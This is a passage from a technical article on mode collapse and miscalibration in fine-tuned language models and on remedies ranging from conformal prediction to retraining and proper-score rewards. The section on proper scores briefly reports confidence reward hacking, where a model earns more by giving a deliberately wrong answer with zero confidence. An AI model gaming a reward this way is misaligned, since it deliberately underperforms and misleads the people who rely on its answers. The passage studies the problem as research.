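The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best distribution, define

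p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p\*(y)).

The first term is fixed, and the remaining sum is the divergence between p and p\*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. Under p\*, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β). The standard DPO loss is built on the same formula. In practice, the starting model has usually been through SFT.

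Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight relative to the second grows by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Its new probability is 0.6 × 7.4/(0.6 × 7.4 + 0.4) ≈ 92%, which leaves about 8% for the second.

| β | Raters prefer the 60% answer | Raters prefer the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|
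| 2 | 71/29 | 48/52 |
| 1 | 80/20 | 36/64 |
| 0.5 | 92/8 | 17/83 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% on the first | over 99.99% on the second |

The upper right cell shows that a reward can also make a distribution more even, if it mildly favors an answer that previously had low probability. Tuned models can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models' outputs are more varied than the distribution they are meant to match. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that further preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reduce the number of functionally different answers, and sometimes increased it. That model had already been fine-tuned, though, so it may have lost much of its variety earlier.

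Whether 92/8 is too narrow depends on what the reward means. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Then 92/8 is right if the evidence favors the first answer by 7.4 to 1. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, and under the standard model of those comparisons, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the first answer 73% of the time, or by 2.7 to 1. Training at β = 0.5 squares those odds, which gives 7.4 to 1, and training at β = 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which turns a moderate majority among raters into near certainty.

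GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a probability above zero. Both use the same formula, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will almost never be sampled. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes it.

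This also weakens the argument that its penalty must make RLHF safer than SFT, since a weak penalty allows an almost complete collapse. The formula can also explain how text-davinci-002 could collapse without RLHF, because selecting answers by rating has the same effect as rewarding them. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Raters give top marks to 74% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the developer uses only top-rated answers for SFT. The split then becomes 0.6 × 0.74 to 0.4 × 0.10, which is again about 92/8.

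Real training often stops far from the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. It also doesn't explain Kirk and colleagues' result that stronger penalties led to less variety.

### When raters reward familiar text

Preference data can narrow a distribution even if no answer is better than another. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a liking for text that feels familiar. They measure familiarity by the log probability that a base model gives to the text, and write the reward as

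r(y) = true quality + α ln p₀(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. Since exp((α/β) ln p₀(y)) equals p₀(y) to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base distribution raised to a power above 1. With α and β both at 0.5, the power is 2, and a 60/40 split becomes 36 to 16, or about 69/31. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same split. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2 would restore 60/40.

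Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated by people for several qualities. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. The standard errors were 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

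The cause is less certain. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects quality that the correctness rating missed. We also can't predict the amount of narrowing from these estimates alone, because it depends on β. But the bias would matter even with a perfect reward model, since it would be in the ratings themselves. Reward models' bias toward confident answers, which Leng and colleagues found, would enter the formula in the same way.

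Evidence for the theory's prediction about temperature is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues' results agree with it, since a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF models' calibration on multiple-choice questions. But West and Potts could not restore uniform random numbers by raising the temperature. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a temperature of 1.4 hardly changed text-davinci-002's answers, and 1.9 produced gibberish rather than real alternatives. Raising a distribution to a power also can't change which answer is most likely, yet the numbers text-davinci-002 chose most often seemed mostly unrelated to davinci's.

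Adjusting the temperature might not undo the bias. The formula applies the temperature to whole answers, but software applies it to one token at a time, and the two are equivalent only for single-token answers. The penalty is also normally measured against the SFT model, so even a perfect correction would not recover what SFT had removed. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible cause of narrowing among equally good answers, but it can't account for all the collapse that researchers have observed.

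### Rewards from automatic checks

With verifiable rewards, correct answers usually earn 1 and wrong answers 0, so the formula predicts that correct answers keep their relative probabilities. If a model starts with 48% on one correct answer, 12% on another and 40% on errors, a small β removes the errors and leaves 80% and 20%. The ratio between the two correct answers stays at 4 to 1 at any penalty strength.

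Training can narrow a model's distribution more than the optimum of its objective would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. The optimum would have kept some of both unless the starting model's preference was extreme, so chance during training probably contributed. Once a model happens to produce more 1s, training reinforces 1 more often.

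The narrowing looks much milder in the Olmo 3 results. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though their training had no penalty. How much variety they lost depended on what the training rewarded. Models trained to follow format instructions kept 99%, and those trained on code kept 88%. But in the Instruct route, the final stage removed variety on GSM8K equal to 37% of the base model's.

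RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it learned less. Its models got 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories were no better than the base model's, according to a language model judge.

A fairer comparison uses models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Think models aren't usually made to skip their reasoning, but the result suggests that training with verifiable rewards narrowed Olmo 3 less than training it to imitate two other models.

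## Widening distributions that are too narrow

Developers can prevent some narrowing by changing how they train a model, but most people work with one that is already trained. Their options depend on whether they have access to the model's weights, its token probabilities, or only its answers. The right remedy also depends on which distribution is too narrow, since widening a model's stated ranges won't make its repeated answers more varied.

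| Remedy | Access | What it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for probabilities and drawing from them | Answers | Sampled distribution | Lower quality in some smaller models |
| Split conformal prediction | Answers, and past questions with known outcomes | Stated ranges | Wider ranges |
| Fitted temperature | Token probabilities, and questions with known answers | Token-level distribution | One setting may not suit every subject |
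| Fine-tuning on varied answers or random draws | Weights | Token-level and sampled distributions | Weaker arithmetic or instruction-following |
| Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | Weights | Probabilities of answer options | Training for each model |
| Reinforcement learning with a proper score | Weights | Stated confidence | A reward that the model may exploit |

### Asking for probabilities and drawing from them

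Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could write down distributions that it couldn't sample from. The simplest way to correct a sampled distribution is therefore to ask the model for the probabilities and draw from them with ordinary software. If the model writes 70% for option A and 30% for option B, a random number generator picks A 70% of the time. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that this method takes fewer resources than retraining and is exact whenever someone can write the distribution down. But it can't correct the probabilities themselves, so if the model writes 95% where 70% would be right, the draws will still be too narrow.

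For requests with too many possible answers to list, such as stories or jokes, Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, a prompt that asks for five responses in one reply, each with a probability. A program can then choose one at random according to those probabilities. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of its base model's variety in poems with this prompt, compared with 23.8% with ordinary requests.

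Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several responses at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all the answers in one list. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, allowed up to 100 answers to simple questions, gave 92% of the possible answers with a plain list and 89% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

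Even when it works, verbalized sampling may not produce the distribution a user wants. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its probabilities, averaged over ten replies, were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. A user who wants every state to be equally likely would do better to pick from a list with a random number generator. Some evidence suggests that the method can match human behavior, though. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1's donations under verbalized sampling were about as close to real people's as those of a Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations.

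On questions with many correct answers, nearly all the responses were still correct. The quality of creative writing fell somewhat, mostly in smaller models, and asking for too many responses per reply also lowered it.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao and colleagues left part of the random choice to the model. A program supplies fair coin flips, and the model decides which to keep. To get 70% heads, it should keep every head and 43% of the tails. This method cut the average distance from the correct distribution from about 0.20 to between 0.05 and 0.11 for the four models tested, whereas software that made the draw itself would have had no such error.

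### Widening ranges with split conformal prediction

A tester who has past questions with known outcomes can use the widening factor that tests for narrowness to correct it too, by stretching every new range by that factor. *Split conformal prediction* instead extends each end of the range by a fixed amount, and has a coverage guarantee.

Suppose a model has given 80% ranges for the average weight of nine groups of people, in kilograms.

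| Range | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 78 to 84 | 81 | −3 |
| 70 to 76 | 75 | −1 |
| 82 to 88 | 90 | 2 |
| 65 to 73 | 69 | −4 |
| 74 to 80 | 73 | 1 |
| 88 to 94 | 99 | 5 |
| 60 to 66 | 64 | −2 |
| 79 to 83 | 86 | 3 |
| 71 to 77 | 64 | 7 |

1. Score each range by how far the true value fell outside it. If the value fell inside, the score is minus its distance from the nearer end.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, which gives −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.
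3. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 is 8, so the tester takes the eighth score, 5.
4. Move both ends of every new range outward by that amount. A new range of 80 to 86 becomes 75 to 91.

The original ranges contained only four of the nine true values. The widened ranges should contain 80% of true values, because a tenth question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among all ten scores, and the widened range contains the true value if that rank is 8 or less.

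This argument assumes the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning any order of the ten would have been equally probable. Questions drawn at random from the same pool meet this condition. Questions about next year may not, because an oil shock could make every new question harder than the old ones. A new version of the model or a different prompt would also break the guarantee.

The 80% is also an average over the sets of past questions that a tester might have had. With only nine past questions, the true coverage typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 500 past questions and 90% ranges, it typically differs from 90% by about 1.3 points. Higher confidence levels require more past questions, and 99% ranges require at least 99.

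Epstein and colleagues applied the method to FermiEval, where the models' 99% ranges had contained about 65% of the answers. On the half of the questions reserved for testing, the corrected ranges contained close to the requested percentage of answers for all three models. The table shows the interval scores before and after the correction. Lower scores are better.

| Confidence level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok |
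|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 → 21.6 | 27.9 → 20.8 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 63.7 → 43.6 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 321.9 → 122.2 | 237.6 → 109.0 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The corrected ranges scored better in every case, and the 99% ranges improved most. GPT-4o-mini's 99% score also improved when the ranges were built from its token probabilities, but only to 191.0. Even the corrected scores are poor. They are in powers of ten, so a range 109 powers of ten wide that always contained the answer would score as well as GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% ranges.

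The guarantee applies to all questions together, not to each subject, so each subject needs its own correction, as with widening factors. If the questions use different units, the tester can divide each score by the width of its range before sorting, then multiply the score chosen as the correction by the width of each new range. The method moves both ends of a range by the same amount, so if the model consistently overestimates, it's better to correct the estimates first.

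### Fitting a temperature

A tester who has the token probabilities can find the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* that, on multiple-choice questions, a fitted temperature reduced the calibration error from 10.8% to 1.5% for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, without changing any answers.

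Luo and colleagues also developed a way to fit the temperature without knowing the correct answers. It brings the tuned model's probabilities closer to the base model's and compares how the two models' predictions change from layer to layer. Its errors were 2.9% and 2.4%. The method requires access to both models' internals and relies on the base model being well calibrated.

Raising the temperature works well if fine-tuning has sharpened all the probabilities mildly and by a similar amount, as it apparently did in Kadavath and colleagues' models. It fails if one option has nearly all the probability on some questions but not on others. Suppose the correct probabilities are 75/25 for one question and 60/40 for another.

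| Tuned model's probabilities | At temperature 2 | At temperature 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 75% and 25% | 52% and 48% |
| 99.9999% and 0.0001% | 99.9% and 0.1% | 60% and 40% |

A temperature of 2 corrects the predictive distribution for the first question but hardly changes the second, while a temperature of 34 corrects the second but makes the first nearly 50/50.

High temperatures also make the model generate gibberish, as text-davinci-002 did at a temperature of 1.9. At a temperature of 34, a nonsense token that was a billionth as likely as the top token becomes more than half as likely as the top token. Rescaling the probabilities of a fixed list of options avoids this, but there is no such list when the model is writing a story.

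### Retraining on varied answers

Someone with access to a model's weights can train it on examples that have the desired spread. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does this with base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Its data cover more than 90 tasks, including individual people's survey answers, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example has a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and the log loss applies only to the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it minimizes its expected loss by matching the distribution of outputs. Predicting the later outputs trains it to adjust its predictions to the earlier ones.

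The table compares three versions of Gemma 3 12B on tasks from outside the training data. The first two rows use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical.

| Measure (lower is better) | Base | Chat | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Divergence, international opinion survey | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
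| Calibration error, World Values Survey | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |

Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base model did in 10 of 21 comparisons, which covered three model families and seven sets of questions. It did about equally well in 10 and worse in one. It also made the output more varied than a chat model's. On tasks with many valid answers, such as naming items of a certain kind, 100 answers from the Gemma chat model included 6.2 different valid ones on average, compared with 40.5 from the retrained Gemma.

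The retrained models were about as capable as their base models but generally less capable than the chat models. The retrained models also often failed to follow specific instructions, such as a request for an answer in five words. Spectrum Tuning therefore produces specialized models for simulation or brainstorming, which can't yet replace chat models.

Plain SFT can also correct a chat model's distribution, given enough answers from the population the model should represent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. It measured the probability that two answers from the same demographic group match, then divided the model's probability by the human one. For example, if people split 70/30 on a question, two of their answers match 58% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has a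 ratio of 1/0.58, or about 1.7.

Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But small datasets could do harm. Early training on a US survey raised one model's ratio from close to the human level to 2.2. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers are right, because a model that splits 30/70 where people split 70/30 would also have that ratio.

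### Training on random numbers

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether training on examples that are very easy to make could teach a model to sample in general. They trained 12 tuned models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw one number from a named mathematical distribution, and compared two kinds of training target.

The *exact target* gives the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid numbers are 12, 15 and 27, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 with probability 50%, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 40% and 5 with probability 60%. The *sampled target* is simpler to prepare. A program draws numbers from the distribution, and the model trains on them with the ordinary log loss.

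Each sampled number contains less information, so Baldelli and colleagues used about ten times as many training steps for that version. With the same number of steps, the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers measured error by sorting the model's numbers and averaging their distances from the correct quantiles. On 12 kinds of distribution left out of training, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. No single temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and an equally good fit.

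The training also affected requests with no numbers in them. When Gemma 3 27B answered requests for random items, such as cities and animals, 100 times each, 5.8% of its answers were distinct before training, 40.1% after training with exact targets and 30.0% after training with sampled ones. The answers became more varied, but this doesn't show that they were better calibrated, because such requests have no agreed distribution. On NoveltyBench, a test that rewards answers for being both different and good, eight of the 12 models improved. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, scored lower because the quality of its answers fell, even though they became more varied.

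The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less. Most models also did worse on a combined test of general ability, though some of the larger ones improved. Nearly all the models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so the training hadn't simply flattened all their probabilities.

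### Retraining after preference fine-tuning

Training on ordinary exam questions can reduce a model's overconfidence on questions with one right answer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) trained four models that had been through DPO or RLHF on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The main version of the method, called *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, is SFT on the letter of the correct answer. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so training lowers confidence where the model is often wrong.

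The table gives calibration errors on new questions from the same sources, and on a science test from a different source.

| Model | Same sources: before | Fitted temperature | Retrained | Different source: before | Fitted temperature | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
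| OLMo-2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On questions from the same sources, retraining did better than a fitted temperature for all four models, and accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4 percentage points. On questions from the different source, retraining did much better for two models and no better for the other two. Retraining did little harm to chat quality, since a GPT-4 judge comparing chat answers directly chose the retrained model's 46% to 62% of the time.

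A heavier version of the training, which also covered the text of the questions, raised accuracy on the familiar sources to between 60% and 85%, with somewhat larger calibration errors. On the different source, it was no more accurate than the lighter version. Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether the method would improve the percentages a model states or the variety of its free text.

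### Putting a proper score in the reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state honest probabilities. In the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns 1 point if the answer is correct, minus a Brier penalty for the confidence. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

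The best confidence to state is therefore *p*. The reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scores don't preserve this second incentive, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a particular class of them. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average, even if the model reported its confidence honestly. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studied a broader family of rewards, reports that confidence reward hacking occurs on practical datasets.

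This kind of reward does not widen the sampled distribution. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best policy is to answer "heads, 70%" on every run.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that corrects the answer probabilities instead. The model picks an option at random according to its probabilities. The reward is 1 if that option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives A 90% and B 10%, but A is right only 70% of the time and B 30%. The average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for A and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for B, so training shifts probability from A to B until the split is 70/30. On average, each step changes the model in the direction that most improves its Brier score. If the developers know the correct answers, they can train on the Brier score directly and avoid the noise from random choices.

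### Testing the correction

After applying a correction, the tester should draw a new PIT histogram or reliability diagram on fresh questions and check that a proper score has improved. The score is necessary because a forecast can be calibrated and still be useless.

Suppose a model estimates the average weight of each of many groups, and these averages have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, but its predictive distributions have a standard deviation of 1. One correction doubles the standard deviation of each predictive distribution. Another ignores the model's estimates and gives every group the same distribution, centred on the overall average with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms.

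| Forecast | Coverage of 90% ranges | Width of 90% ranges | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 3.3 | 1.22 |
| Doubled standard deviation | 90% | 6.6 | 1.13 |
| Same distribution for every group | 90% | 32.9 | 5.64 |

Both corrections produce a flat PIT histogram, but the second makes the forecasts useless, raising their CRPS to more than four times its original value. Xiao, Hou and colleagues saw this happen in a real model. When they trained it only to reduce calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but the model's accuracy on four-option questions was 25%, the same as random guessing.

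The tester should require both better calibration and a better score, because a model can improve its score by becoming better informed and still be overconfident.

Sampled distributions need a different test. For coins and dice, the tester can measure the total variation distance between the model's samples and the target distribution, using probabilities that were left out of training. For simulated survey respondents, the tester should use new questions and compare the whole distribution of answers, because simulated answers can be as varied as real ones and still be wrong.

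Tests of arithmetic and instruction-following are also worth repeating after any retraining, because Baldelli and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues found losses there. The retrained model should beat the original model with a fitted temperature, since fitting a temperature takes far less compute than retraining.
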